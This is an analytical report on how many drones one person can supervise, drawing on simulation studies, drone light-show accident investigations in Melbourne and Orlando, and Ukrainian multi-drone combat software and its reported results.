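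The paper recommends adding drones a few at a time and, where possible, removing them in larger groups. This advice is easy to try, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports no significance tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The participants also had nothing to control, and the researchers point out that software could often flag a missing drone automatically.

### Police officers watching several video feeds

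An operator using drones to search a building for an armed person can hardly avoid looking at what each drone sees. Stone, Schnieders and colleagues began with a single drone in *Human-Robot Interaction with Drones and Drone Swarms in Law Enforcement Clearing Operations*. Fourteen officers each cleared a one-storey building twice, in varying order: once alone and once with a drone that another person flew into the rooms on their instructions.

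The search took almost twice as long with the drone, averaging 216 seconds instead of 110. Narrow doorways slowed the drone down, and the officer and the drone's pilot had to keep talking to each other. The officers missed one of nine hidden people with the drone and three of nine without it. The difference is encouraging, but a gap of two people is too small to rule out chance. The officers also felt better informed and less pressed for time with the drone.

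Several drones could make up the lost time by searching different rooms at once. The second experiment tested only whether officers could follow the video. They watched recorded searches by one drone and by three drones, with the three feeds shown side by side on one screen or on three separate screens. *Assessment of Human and Multiple UAVs Interaction in Police Clearing Operations* (2020), a master's thesis by Cong Xu, who is not the Xu behind FleetScape, appears to describe the same 40 viewings. It gives the number of officers as ten and breaks down their errors.

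| | Viewings | With a person hidden | Wrong room marked | Person missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Three drones, one screen | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Three drones, three screens | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Both publications report accuracy across all 40 viewings, of which officers got 35 right. Half of the recordings showed an empty building, and all five errors came from the other half. When there was someone to find, officers were wrong in 20% of viewings with one drone, 20% with three feeds on one screen and 40% with three screens. The last two percentages are based on five viewings each, too few to show which layout is better.

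The effect on workload was clearer. Officers found three feeds on one screen more mentally demanding than a single feed. With three screens, the rise in mental demand was not statistically significant, but officers still found the task harder and more rushed than with one drone. Using three feeds did not measurably improve their accuracy.

The two publications also reach opposite conclusions about the screens. Stone and colleagues describe separate screens as less stressful, because officers could tell the drones' paths apart more easily. Xu prefers a single screen because the only person missed completely was missed in the three-screen group. One case is a poor basis for choosing equipment, even though overlooking a gunman is the worst error an officer could make. The thesis also contradicts itself on which layout officers found more complex.

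Stone and colleagues report that a swarm significantly shortens the operation, and according to Xu, searches with one drone took about five times as long as those with three. However, the officers watched recordings to the end, and none cleared a building with three drones. The times therefore don't show how long an officer would need to direct three drones, make sense of their video and then go in. Somebody would also have to fly the drones. In the interviews, five of the ten officers said they would rather work with a human drone operator than with a fully automated drone.

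### What FleetScape's pilots lost track of

The six pilots in the inspection study by Xu and colleagues had to both notice problems and fix them. As their fleets grew, they kept some kinds of knowledge much better than others.

When the researchers froze the simulation and asked the pilots which buildings had drones at work, scores rose with fleet size, from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. The rise may not reflect better awareness, since "all of them" is a good guess when fifteen drones are spread over five buildings. When the researchers asked how many buildings had at least one finished side, scores fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The pilots could still see where the drones were working but understood less of what the drones had achieved. They noticed some of this, and their ratings of their own awareness dropped from 7.7 to 4.8.

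The pilots' plans also became simpler with larger fleets. With five drones, one pilot had time to redirect them so that they finished the smaller buildings first. With a large fleet, he stopped doing this and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. Another planned before take-off, placing routes by hand because he expected the default ones to cause trouble with fifteen drones. A third repeatedly went through a mental checklist of spacing, finished surfaces, alarms and batteries.

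Several of the difficulties came from the interface. Pilots had trouble selecting a moving drone in a crowded part of the 3D model and had to look it up on the status board instead. They asked for a way to group drones by building and for routes they could inspect before launch. Both features would bring FleetScape closer to the plays used in OFFSET.

The researchers did not test another interface, so they cannot show that their three-dimensional model helped. They treat the calculated limit of 10.6 drones as an upper bound, because real radio delays and poor video would make each repair take longer. They regard five to ten drones as the practical range, but this estimate comes from missions of only seven minutes.

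### NASA's pilots with up to five large aircraft

Even five aircraft were a heavy load for one pilot in a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues gave active-duty drone pilots one, three or five aircraft modelled on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone. Fifteen pilots took part according to the method section, which matches the statistics, although the number in the abstract is sixteen.

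In each 40-minute run, the pilot sent the aircraft to marked areas, set up an orbit over each one, timed it for four or five minutes with an on-screen stopwatch and then chose the next area. The pilot also had to coordinate with air traffic control and twice find something on a camera feed, such as a fire or a traffic accident. Six times per run, an aircraft was on course to come too close to other traffic. A warning system sounded an alarm and marked the headings and altitudes to avoid, and the pilot had to steer clear.

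| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that ended too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time to return to course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Time wasted per orbit | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Missions completed per aircraft (by division) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Pilots kept their aircraft safely apart almost every time, however many they were flying. Only one of the three failures came from a late reaction. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic in time but turned back towards the planned route too soon.

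The delays occurred in tasks that had no alarm. With five aircraft, an orbit that should have lasted four or five minutes overran by an average of three and a half minutes. The stopwatch made no sound when the time was up, and pilots got no signal when the danger had passed and an aircraft could return to its route. Pilots who had turned to another aircraft therefore came back late.

Pilots also had trouble with two alarms at once. The display showed full traffic information for only one aircraft at a time, and pilots usually dealt with that aircraft first. They took 30 seconds on average to respond to the other, twice as long as when only one aircraft was in danger. Sometimes they did not notice the second conflict until its alarm became more urgent.

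The pilots said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft by themselves. They wanted to enter routes and orbit times in advance, and about 70% would have accepted automatic avoidance in urgent cases. Monk and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, letting several pilots share a pool of aircraft so that one can hand over an aircraft in trouble to a colleague. This would spread out sudden demands, but the colleague would first have to find out what the aircraft was doing and why it needed help.

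### Why the studies disagree

Wing's pilots felt no extra strain with 76 drones, while NASA's pilots found managing five aircraft hard work. Experience and equipment may explain part of the gap, but the studies differed mainly in how much work each additional drone created.

| Study | Drones per person | What each extra drone added | Workload with more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | about 30, then 76 | One more symbol on a display, no separate decisions | No measurable change |
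| Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24 | One more moving object to keep in view | Depended on the previous number after small changes |
| Stone and colleagues | 1 or 3 | One more video to watch | Higher |
| Xu and colleagues | 5, 10 or 15 | More positioning faults to repair | Higher |
| Monk and colleagues | 1, 3 or 5 | Another route and stopwatch to manage by hand | Higher, according to the pilots |

Based on the estimates used for FleetScape's fan-out, five drones would take up 47% of a pilot's time, ten would take up 94%, and fifteen would take up 141%.

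The same arithmetic shows how much the Wing result depends on reliable drones. Suppose each drone needed the pilot for 25 seconds, about as long as in FleetScape, but only once an hour. That would take 12 minutes of every hour with 29 drones and 32 minutes with 76. If each drone needed help twice an hour, a pilot could still easily handle 29 drones, but 76 would require 63 minutes of attention per hour, more than one pilot could give.

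The researchers' choices about exceptions also affected the outcome. In FleetScape, the chance of a positioning fault grew in proportion to fleet size. Wing's pilots met the same number of crewed aircraft in both shifts, and pausing the whole fleet once would have been enough. NASA's pilots had six traffic conflicts per run whether they were flying one aircraft or five. In real airspace, five aircraft on separate routes would probably have more conflicts than one, so NASA's good safety record with five may not hold outside the simulator.

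In OFFSET, too, exceptions mattered more than fleet size. It is therefore hard to say how many drones one person can handle unless we know how often exceptions occur, and a rate measured in calm conditions will not apply in a storm or under jamming.

Better alarms can help a person manage more drones, but they also make it easier to overlook anything that does not set one off. NASA's pilots reacted to traffic warnings within seconds but forgot aircraft whose orbits had ended. At Wing, most pilots in their first shift were slow to act on a change in a line of weather text, even though it affected every drone they had in the air.

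## Drone light shows: what two accident investigations found

In July 2023, the two pilots of a drone light show in Melbourne missed a wind reading in the corner of their screen, and 427 of their 500 drones ended up in the harbour. In December 2024, a pilot in Orlando launched about 500 drones with the wrong settings, and one of them seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. Government investigators examined both accidents using flight data, so these failures are unusually well documented.

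### How a small crew flies 500 drones

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains how a show works in its final report on the Melbourne accident, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). Designers plan the show on a computer and produce a file with a separate route for each drone. Each route lists the points the drone has to reach, the time it has to reach each one, and the colour of its light. At the site, the pilot loads the file into a ground station (a laptop and a Wi-Fi network) and sends each drone its route. After the launch command, the drones follow their routes at the listed times.

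The drones in Melbourne were 725-gram quadcopters from the Chinese manufacturer Damoda. They flew as close as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors to detect one another, so they avoided collisions only by following their planned positions and timing. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, so a stationary receiver on the ground measured the error in the satellite signals and supplied corrections that reduced the positioning error to centimetres.

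The drones exchanged no information, so the fleet was not strictly a swarm, although the ATSB calls it one. When the wind pushed one drone off its route, its neighbours kept to theirs. Shows are still useful evidence about what one operator can supervise, because they put far more real drones in the air at once than OFFSET did.

If something goes wrong, the crew can order drones to hold position, fly home, land on the spot, or switch off their motors and fall. These commands work well for a few drones but not for the whole fleet. If hundreds fly home at once, for instance, they are likely to collide.

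Two boundaries, a geofence and an exclusion zone, protect the public. The pilot draws the geofence around the show area and uploads it to the drones. A Damoda drone that crosses it flies home, and if it stays outside, its motors stop and it falls. It may still be moving sideways as it falls, so the crew has to keep people out of the exclusion zone, a further strip beyond the geofence. The zone's width depends on the drones' height, their top speed and the strongest wind they can handle. For a show 122 metres high, the Melbourne operator's own table required 70 metres.

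"One operator" is also a simplification. The Melbourne show had a pilot in command, a copilot, five hired helpers and several boats to keep the harbour clear.

### Melbourne Docklands, 14 July 2023

The show was part of a sporting event at the nearby stadium. Damoda's wind limit for its drones was 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The forecast for an airport 11 kilometres away was winds of about 9 m/s, gusts of 14 m/s and severe turbulence, but the crew expected the wind to ease by evening.

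The crew measured the wind on the ground with a handheld meter. In the last 40 minutes before launch, the steady readings were between 5.5 and 7 m/s. The size of the gusts is less certain. The ATSB's table of readings lists one of 29 knots (15 m/s), but in its summary of the recorded conversations, the pilot mentions several of 29 km/h (8 m/s), almost exactly the drones' limit.

At 18:17, the wind meter showed 7 m/s. The pilot asked what conditions were like at show height, and the copilot answered that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock. Nobody took another reading in the 13 minutes before launch. The operator's checklist called for a reading every five minutes during the last half hour, "if the pilot has capacity".

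The mast of a moored boat stood in the drones' way, so the pilot had to move the show higher but had never moved one in the software before. A colleague who had agreed to help by phone called back eight minutes late. The change took 18 of the last 30 minutes before the show, although someone familiar with the task would have needed about five.

The copilot did little to reduce the pilot's workload. As the company's chief remote pilot, the copilot was senior to the pilot in command but had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot took over several of the copilot's tasks, including dealing with the client. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes for a ten-minute show, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The last item on the checklist was about the pilot's confidence. The pilot answered "Terrified", perhaps as a joke, but launched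 a minute later.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot notices more than 50 drones out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The drones automatically start moving from the launch site to the show area |
| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the fleet to hold position, but has not selected any drones |
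| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches all connected drones; the first autopilot failure appears |
| 18:32:24 | The pilot tells the copilot to switch off the motors of a runaway drone |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| 18:40 | The last working drone has returned |

The crew had about half a minute between the first warnings and the drones' departure for the show area. In that time, the screen flagged more than 120 drones, mostly for being out of position. The software showed this error in blue, the colour for problems that a pilot only needed to monitor. That is reasonable when one drone has drifted by a metre, but when a quarter of the fleet drifts at once, the drift probably has a shared cause. The software's fleet-wide pop-ups covered only failed uploads and commands, so it had no warning for many drones drifting together.

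The explanation was the wind speed, which was shown in the top right corner of the same screen. The software estimated it from how far the drones were leaning and how hard their motors were working. Ten seconds after the launch command, the estimate reached the limit of 8 m/s, and ten seconds later it was 9.9 m/s. In the show area it rose to 18.5 m/s. The software gave no sound or visual alert when the estimate passed the limit. A software update in April had added the feature, but the operator gave its pilots no formal training on the update, and neither of the two pilots knew the feature existed. Both said afterwards that they would have ended the show if they had seen the wind was over the limit.

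Once the drones were over the water, the order to hold position could no longer save them. Their motors were at full power and some drones were leaning by as much as 53 degrees, but they could not produce enough lift to hold position and lost height. For most of them, the screen still showed "hold" mode when contact was lost, because it displayed the order they had received. An open status window covered the map that would have shown where they were.

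In its summary, the ATSB attributes most of the losses to drones switching to emergency modes, but in its detailed analysis it describes drones that were trying to hold position and could not. The second account better fits the screen recording, which shows no sign that most of the drones changed mode.

Meanwhile, the pilot tried to bring the drones with autopilot failures home one by one. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time and now had ten. A common-cause failure leaves many drones waiting for the pilot at once, and these were in the water long before anyone could have dealt with them all.

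The other safeguards had mixed results. The copilot's motor switch worked on the runaway drone, but at least 11 drones crossed the geofence. A public jetty was 62 metres from the edge of the show, and the pilot had placed the geofence 8 to 15 metres beyond that edge, leaving an exclusion zone of 47 to 54 metres instead of the required 70. Raising the show to clear the mast had also taken it to 126 metres, above the permitted 120. The pilot had noticed both problems before launch. The ATSB calculates that a wind of 16 m/s would have required an exclusion zone more than 100 metres wide. Nobody was hurt, but the data don't show whether any drones left the zone.

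Testing the wind with a single drone first could have prevented the accident. The ATSB thinks a test drone would very probably have met the same wind as the fleet. Five weeks before the accident, the operator had revised its wind plan to include the option of sending up one drone to test the wind at show height. The same revision raised the company's own wind limit from 7.2 to 7.9 m/s. The plan was attached to the event documents, but the checklists did not mention it, and the pilot did not know about the new option.

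The operator now sends up test drones, has two regulator-approved pilots at every show, and keeps other people away from the crew before launch. It has also added points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. These decision points would have mattered most in the half minute before the drones left the launch site, when the wind around them was 8 to 10 m/s.

Damoda said a wind alarm was technically possible and that it was considering one, but it made no commitment, so the ATSB formally recommended adding one. The ATSB did not count the missing alarm as a cause, because it could not determine whether an alarm would have helped pilots who did not know about the readout. This seems too cautious, because a pop-up naming the wind limit, like the ones the software already used for failed commands, would have needed no explanation.

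Damoda, the manufacturer, also did much of the technical analysis, although its own software was under scrutiny. The flight logs came only from drones that had not been under water, so the explanation of why the others sank relies partly on data from drones that stayed out of the water. But the main finding does not depend on Damoda alone, because the screen recording, security cameras and airport weather data all point to strong wind. The ATSB also found no sign that anyone had interfered with the satellite signals or taken control of the drones.

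### Lake Eola, Orlando, 21 December 2024

The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traces the problems at the Orlando drone show to the preparations. The weather was fine, with a clear sky and a wind of about 3 m/s.

The company Sky Elements had set out 500 drones on a small peninsula in the lake. About five did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the scheduled start, and then restarted the entire fleet. Everything on the screen turned green except two drones, which the crew took out of the show.

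The drones were supposed to rise in even layers but rose unevenly. As they lit up and moved towards their places in the first picture, some collided and fell. One flew towards the audience. According to the preliminary report, the file with the final flight paths had never reached the drones, and the centre of the show was misaligned.

The NTSB's final report came out in September 2026 and put more weight on the position of the centre point. According to *NTSB* (2026), an article by the local television station WFTV, the pilot had entered a centre point about 5 metres from the intended one, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, several of which crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre point, only 498 drones received the change. The other two may have been the ones the crew had already removed.

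The heading was also wrong, by about 7 degrees. A heading error moves drones further out of place the further they are from the centre of the show. At 100 metres from the centre, this one would move a drone by about 12 metres (2 × 100 × sin 3.5°). Together with the 5-metre error, that would come close to the 18 metres that the NTSB says the show shifted towards the spectators.

The green display showed none of this. Green evidently meant that a drone was ready to fly, even if its route started in the wrong place. To notice the problem, the pilot would have had to compare the show's position with the drones on the ground, just after the crew had spent the last minutes before takeoff getting the network to work.

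The geofence was wrong as well. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had cut the buffer between the edge of the show and the fence from 5 metres to 1, so that a stray drone would reach the fence sooner, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. More importantly, the wrong heading had brought the fence too close to the audience. The fence took its position from the same settings as the flight paths, so it could not catch an error in those settings.

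FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) gives the final report's flight data for the drone that hit the boy. The drone was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and then came down after its sensors registered an impact. It reached up to 106 km/h before it crossed the geofence, and its last recorded speed was about 72 km/h. At these speeds, it would have covered the extra 4 metres of the correct buffer in a fifth of a second or less, so that buffer alone would probably not have kept it away from the crowd, though 18 metres more distance might have. The drone weighed almost a kilogram, and the boy needed open-heart surgery.

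The pilot lost control of 43 drones, according to FOX 35 Orlando, but let the rest continue. He told investigators that pausing the show and bringing the drones back through one another's paths would have been more dangerous. The remaining drones finished the show and landed safely, which supports his decision but doesn't prove it was right. A pause after the first collisions would probably have come too late for the boy. Stopping before take-off would have been more useful. The pilot later said that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference.

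The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site, and it also criticised the company's oversight. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists a licence suspension in 2025 for several safety violations at the show. That holds the pilot responsible, but it does not explain how one person could enter the wrong position for a whole fleet without anyone noticing. Sky Elements has addressed that problem more directly by requiring two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists and an independent check of the settings. It has also locked the flight settings and enlarged the safety zones.

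In Melbourne, every drone had a correct route but met the same wind. In Orlando, the wind was harmless, but the flight paths and the fence both depended on a wrong position in one laptop. Spare drones would not have helped in either case, because they would have flown in the same wind or with the same settings.

### Sydney in 2026, and the missing accident rate

All the drones in a show also depend on radio links, and a problem with those links may have caused an accident in Sydney on 25 May 2026. About 1,000 drones had taken off at the Vivid Sydney festival when some began to come down. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026) reports that 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on the ground or on structures, including a bridge. The festival cancelled its remaining drone shows.

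The operator, Skymagic, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency". It said the change had made the drones' positions less accurate, so a number of them had made emergency landings, according to Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*. If so, the emergency landings worked as programmed, but the company still lost dozens of drones because they were over water. Skymagic also said that the pilots had stopped the fleet in the air and then sent the unaffected drones home, as Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* reports. In Melbourne, by contrast, the drones had been unable to hold position when ordered to.

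Skymagic says no drone left the safety boundary. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* said one came down within metres of people he was with. Both accounts could be true if the boundary was too close to the public, as it was in Melbourne. So far, the radio explanation comes only from the operator. The ATSB (2026) lists no injuries and expects to finish its investigation in the last quarter of the year.

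| Show | Drones | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, 2023 | 500 | 427 | 85% |
| Orlando, 2024 | about 500 | 43 | about 9% |
| Sydney, 2026 | about 1,000 | 89 | about 9% |

These percentages describe three shows that went wrong, so they are not accident rates. Calculating a rate would require the total number of shows companies flew over the same period, which neither the investigators' reports nor the press coverage gives.

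Individual pilots' records can't be used to estimate the industry's accident rate. The pilot in Orlando had worked on about 300 shows in three years, but investigators looked at this pilot only after the accident, so one accident in 300 shows is not a sound estimate for the industry. Counting drone flights instead of shows would not help, because one cause can bring down many drones, as when a single spell of wind caused all 427 losses in Melbourne.

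Past success also influenced the decision to launch in Melbourne. The pilot had flown more than 30 shows without an incident, and the operator had never cancelled one because of wind. The ATSB thinks this record made the pilot less likely to expect a bad outcome. Even if all the earlier shows had been flown in similar weather, 30 without an incident would not rule out a failure rate of almost one in ten.

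## Ukraine: one operator and several drones in combat

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so its army has much to gain if one pilot can run several drones. Ukrainian companies and units have been using software to automate the routine parts of a flight while Russian forces jam their radio links and shoot at their drones, which doesn't happen in light shows or most simulators. The evidence is also weaker than in Melbourne, where investigators had flight logs and a screen recording. Almost every figure from Ukraine comes from a company that sells the software, a unit that uses it or a ministry that promotes it.

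Israel reported using a drone swarm in combat before Ukraine did. Its army used one in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, according to The Straits Times, but it is unclear how those drones communicated with one another.

### Who does what in the fielded systems

Flying to the target and back takes up most of a bomber pilot's time. Lasar's Group, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, attacks targets that can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes away. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that the unit uses route-planning software to assign up to five heavy bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike.

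As a rough example, suppose the flight takes 25 minutes each way and the strike takes four. A pilot who stays with one bomber for the whole trip is busy for 54 minutes, so flying five in turn would take four and a half hours. If the bombers take off four minutes apart and fly themselves to and from the target, the pilot can move from one strike to the next. All five are back after 70 minutes, and the pilot has worked for 20 of them. By the fan-out formula, this pilot could serve about 13 bombers (50/4 + 1), or nine at the 70% limit, so a group of five leaves some time for problems on the way.

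One pilot can handle five bombers only if they arrive one at a time. If all five reached their targets together, the last would have to wait 16 minutes for the pilot, draining its battery within reach of enemy fire. Striking with all of them at once would still require one pilot per bomber.

Supply flights work similarly. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) explains that the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite positioning. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. As with Lasar's bombers, nothing in the description suggests that the drones redistribute tasks among themselves, so both systems are multi-drone control rather than swarms in the strict sense.

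Pasika, a system from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, adds radio communication between the drones. It runs on FPV drones, small attack aircraft that a pilot normally steers using an onboard camera. The drones fly themselves to an area chosen in advance and circle there until the operator gives them targets. When an assault begins, drones are already overhead, so the operator does not lose time flying each one out.

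Swarmer's software goes furthest in dividing the work. The company makes no drones and adapts its software to other manufacturers' aircraft. In its best-known arrangement, one operator uses a scout drone to find a target, and two bombers then attack it. Militarnyi reports that with the company's Styx system, the operator defines the mission and the area, while the drones can divide scouting and attack roles among themselves, change their routes and adjust to losses. The usual crew for a group of three drones has been three people: an operator, a planner and a navigator. That is one person per drone, not counting anyone who prepares the aircraft, even though one person may give all the orders.

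| System | Drones per operator | Work done by software | Work left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasar's Group | Up to 5 | Route planning and the flight out and back | Lining up each strike |
| Supply flights | Not published | Routes without collisions, flight without satellite positioning | Marking the area, flying the last minutes |
| Pasika | Not published | Flight to the area and circling | Identifying targets and ordering strikes |
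| Swarmer | 3 in the best-known arrangement | Dividing roles, adjusting routes, carrying out the attack | Setting the area and deciding what to attack |

### Choosing the target

In all three attack systems, a person still decides what to hit. Alex Fink, Swarmer's president, says in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) that people cannot yet trust the technology to judge whether a target matters. He says that once the drones have flown themselves to an area, operators can select targets for them to attack, or pilots can take over and attack manually. The second option saves pilots' time during the flight out, but it needs several pilots for several drones to strike at once.

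Choosing targets also takes time. If ten Pasika drones are circling when an assault starts and the operator takes 30 seconds to find and confirm each target, the tenth drone will get its order after five minutes. That may still be much faster than launching ten drones.

Operators also depend on information that others collected before the flight. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, warn that once drones enter contested airspace and communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence. They add that autonomy can speed up the consequences of an error. If the planners mark the wrong building, a single pilot may notice on the approach, whereas a group of drones that already has its orders may attack as planned. According to the article, Ukrainian units have developed their own thresholds for how reliable information must be, but many of these vary by unit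 or mission.

Reconnaissance is easier to automate because it does not require a decision to attack. Sine Engineering's modules let a Mavic, a small commercial quadcopter, fly to an observation point, work for 30 to 40 minutes and return while the pilot only turns the camera. The company's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, told the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. One operator can run several such drones, but somebody still has to watch the footage. In the police experiments, officers found three video feeds more demanding than one even though they did not have to fly anything.

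### What the reported gains amount to

Pasika has received the clearest praise from a unit. An operator in the National Guard's 11th Brigade, call sign Samosud, told The Economist that the system had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. This fits the way Pasika works, since drones that are already circling can respond sooner. But he didn't say how many assaults, drones or hits there were, so it is impossible to tell how much of the success came from Pasika rather than from having more drones available.

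Ukraine's defence ministry says that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use multi-drone control systematically for supply flights, doubled its deliveries within a month. But the ministry did not publish the starting number of deliveries, the number of drones and crews before and after the change, the weight of the loads or the losses.

Losses could rise faster than deliveries. Suppose the battalion made 100 deliveries and lost 5 drones in the first month, then made 200 deliveries and lost 30 in the second. Deliveries would have doubled, but deliveries per lost drone would have fallen from 20 to about 7. More aircraft, better weather or a greater need for supplies could also have raised the total, even if the software made no difference. Deliveries per operator-hour and losses per flight, recorded over several months, would be a better measure of the technology.

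Swarmer's figures are much larger. The company says its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. Over the 25 months to May 2026, that would be about 130 missions a day. However, "supported" could include flights in which the software only helped one drone to navigate. The Straits Times dates the first reported success of the scout and two bombers to September 2025, almost a year and a half after the count began. Many of the earlier missions may have used only parts of the software, or the company may not have publicised its first group attacks. In either case, the total cannot be read as 100,000 swarm attacks.

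The total has also stayed the same in the company's published results. Swarmer gave it as "more than 100,000" in its first-quarter results in May (Swarmer, 2026), then repeated the number in its second-quarter results in August (Swarmer, 2026) and in its third-quarter results (Swarmer, 2026). The company may have kept using a round number while its missions increased, so the total doesn't show current use.

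Swarmer listed its shares on the American Nasdaq exchange in March 2026, so it now has to publish its accounts.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter | $110,704 | $20,325 |
| Revenue, second quarter | $138,206 | $216,413 |
| Revenue, third quarter | $35,771 | $25,554 |
| Total for nine months (by addition) | $284,681 | $262,292 |

These sums are very small for software used so much in combat. The company attributed the first-quarter fall to the end of service work for the customer that had historically been its largest in Ukraine, and it expects no further revenue from that customer. Operating expenses rose to about $9.4 million in the third quarter of 2026.

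Low revenue does not prove that few units use the software. In the first quarter, Swarmer won a $2.8 million contract for more than 16,000 licences, at most $175 each, for SkyKnight quadcopter bombers and other aircraft. It later put the value of the SkyKnight programme at $3.9 million. In the second quarter, it invoiced $1.5 million under the programme and collected $1.4 million, but counted only $0.2 million as revenue. It recorded most of the rest as an advance, which normally means that the customer has paid for something the company has yet to deliver. Third-quarter revenue came mainly from support services, which suggests that Swarmer had delivered few of the licences by the end of September.

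A bomber can also carry the licensed software without flying in a group. Existing customers hold upgrade options that could raise the value of the arrangement to about $14.2 million, so the basic licence probably covers only part of what the software can do. The orders are good evidence that a manufacturer wants Swarmer's software on its drones, but weaker evidence that one operator will command many of them.

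Swarmer has agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of ground robots with preliminary, unaudited revenue of $42.1 million in the first nine months of 2026. Fink describes the deal as part of a move from standalone software to complete defence systems.

### Jamming, batteries and ground crews

Electronic warfare could still disrupt the supply drones, although the ministry calls them "invulnerable" to it because they fly without satellite positioning. Jamming satellite signals may no longer stop them, but the operator needs a working radio or data link to fly the last minutes by hand. The ministry also credits secure communications with keeping the drones on course, so they may depend on their links for navigation as well.

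Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, makes a more careful claim in *Рои дронов*, an interview with the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал. He says that if jamming cuts the link to the operator, the drones can keep working as a group because the links between them are much harder to jam. His company designed the software to cope with losing up to 90% of data packets and with drones constantly dropping out of the network. A drone that loses all its links stops synchronising with the others and is left alone on the battlefield with its last task unfinished.

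Losing 90% of packets still slows a group down. If each message has a 10% chance of arriving, a drone has to send it about 22 times to have a 90% chance that at least one copy gets through (1 − 0.9^22). At ten messages a second, that takes a little over two seconds, during which a drone moving at 15 metres per second covers about 33 metres. This delay hardly matters when the drones are dividing up an area, but it could matter when two of them are closing in on the same target. The calculation assumes that packets are lost at random, and a jammer that blocks everything for ten seconds would cause a much longer gap.

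Links between the drones cannot replace the link to the operator if a person has to approve each target. When heavy jamming cuts a group off from its operator, the drones can fly on, keep apart and perhaps finish attacks already ordered. They cannot get approval for a new target, and the operator can no longer call off an attack. The drones then have to wait, go home or choose targets themselves. Fink, who promises that people will decide, rules out the last option for now.

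Larger groups also put more strain on the network. Drones often use a mesh network, in which each drone passes on messages for the others. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because such networks are difficult to scale. In the simplest design, every drone repeats every other drone's message, so the number of transmissions in one round of updates is roughly the square of the number of drones, or 9 for 3 drones and 625 for 25. Better designs need far fewer transmissions, but all the drones still compete for the same radio frequencies. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, but does not claim to have used that many in combat.

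Lasar's Group uses satellite internet to avoid the limits of ordinary radio. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that the group's bombers carry Starlink terminals, which lets pilots work from bunkers in the rear while ground crews launch the aircraft closer to the front. It calls these bombers nearly unjammable and says the unit flies hundreds of missions a night. But a failure of the satellite service could disconnect all five of a pilot's bombers at once. The unit has not published how many of its missions use the five-bomber arrangement or how many aircraft it loses.

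Other units plan around gaps in radio coverage. The FSV Platform, made by the Ukrainian company Farsight Vision, builds three-dimensional maps from drone images and estimates where jamming or terrain will break the link, so pilots can avoid those places. Ground robots made by DevDroid instead cross small areas without a signal autonomously, and the operator takes over again on the other side.

Battery life limits the advantage of drones that circle until they are needed. Suppose each Pasika drone can circle for 12 minutes after reaching its area and still have enough power to attack. To keep four overhead all the time, the unit would have to launch one every three minutes, or 20 an hour. Some would find a target and the rest would have to fly back or land, but the ground crew would be busy the whole time. Circling therefore suits an expected attack better than an all-day watch.

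Cutting the number of pilots also shrinks the whole unit by a smaller proportion. If each of five bombers needed a pilot and a ground crew of three, the unit would have 20 people. Having one pilot fly all five would cut the number of pilots by 80% but the unit by only 20%, to 16 people. Staggered launches might let the same ground crew prepare several bombers in turn, which would save more people than sharing a pilot. Automated launches could also help, though Yevhen Lesin, of the 412th Nemesis drone brigade, warns that automated launches from ground robots create technical problems and take more people.

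Kupriienko says a pilot flying one drone can step in when something goes wrong, but one person cannot rescue a group of 20. The software therefore needs a prepared response to a lost link, lost navigation or a bomb that fails to release, and the right response can depend on whether the drone is above Ukrainian or Russian positions. He gives this as a reason swarms are still uncommon.

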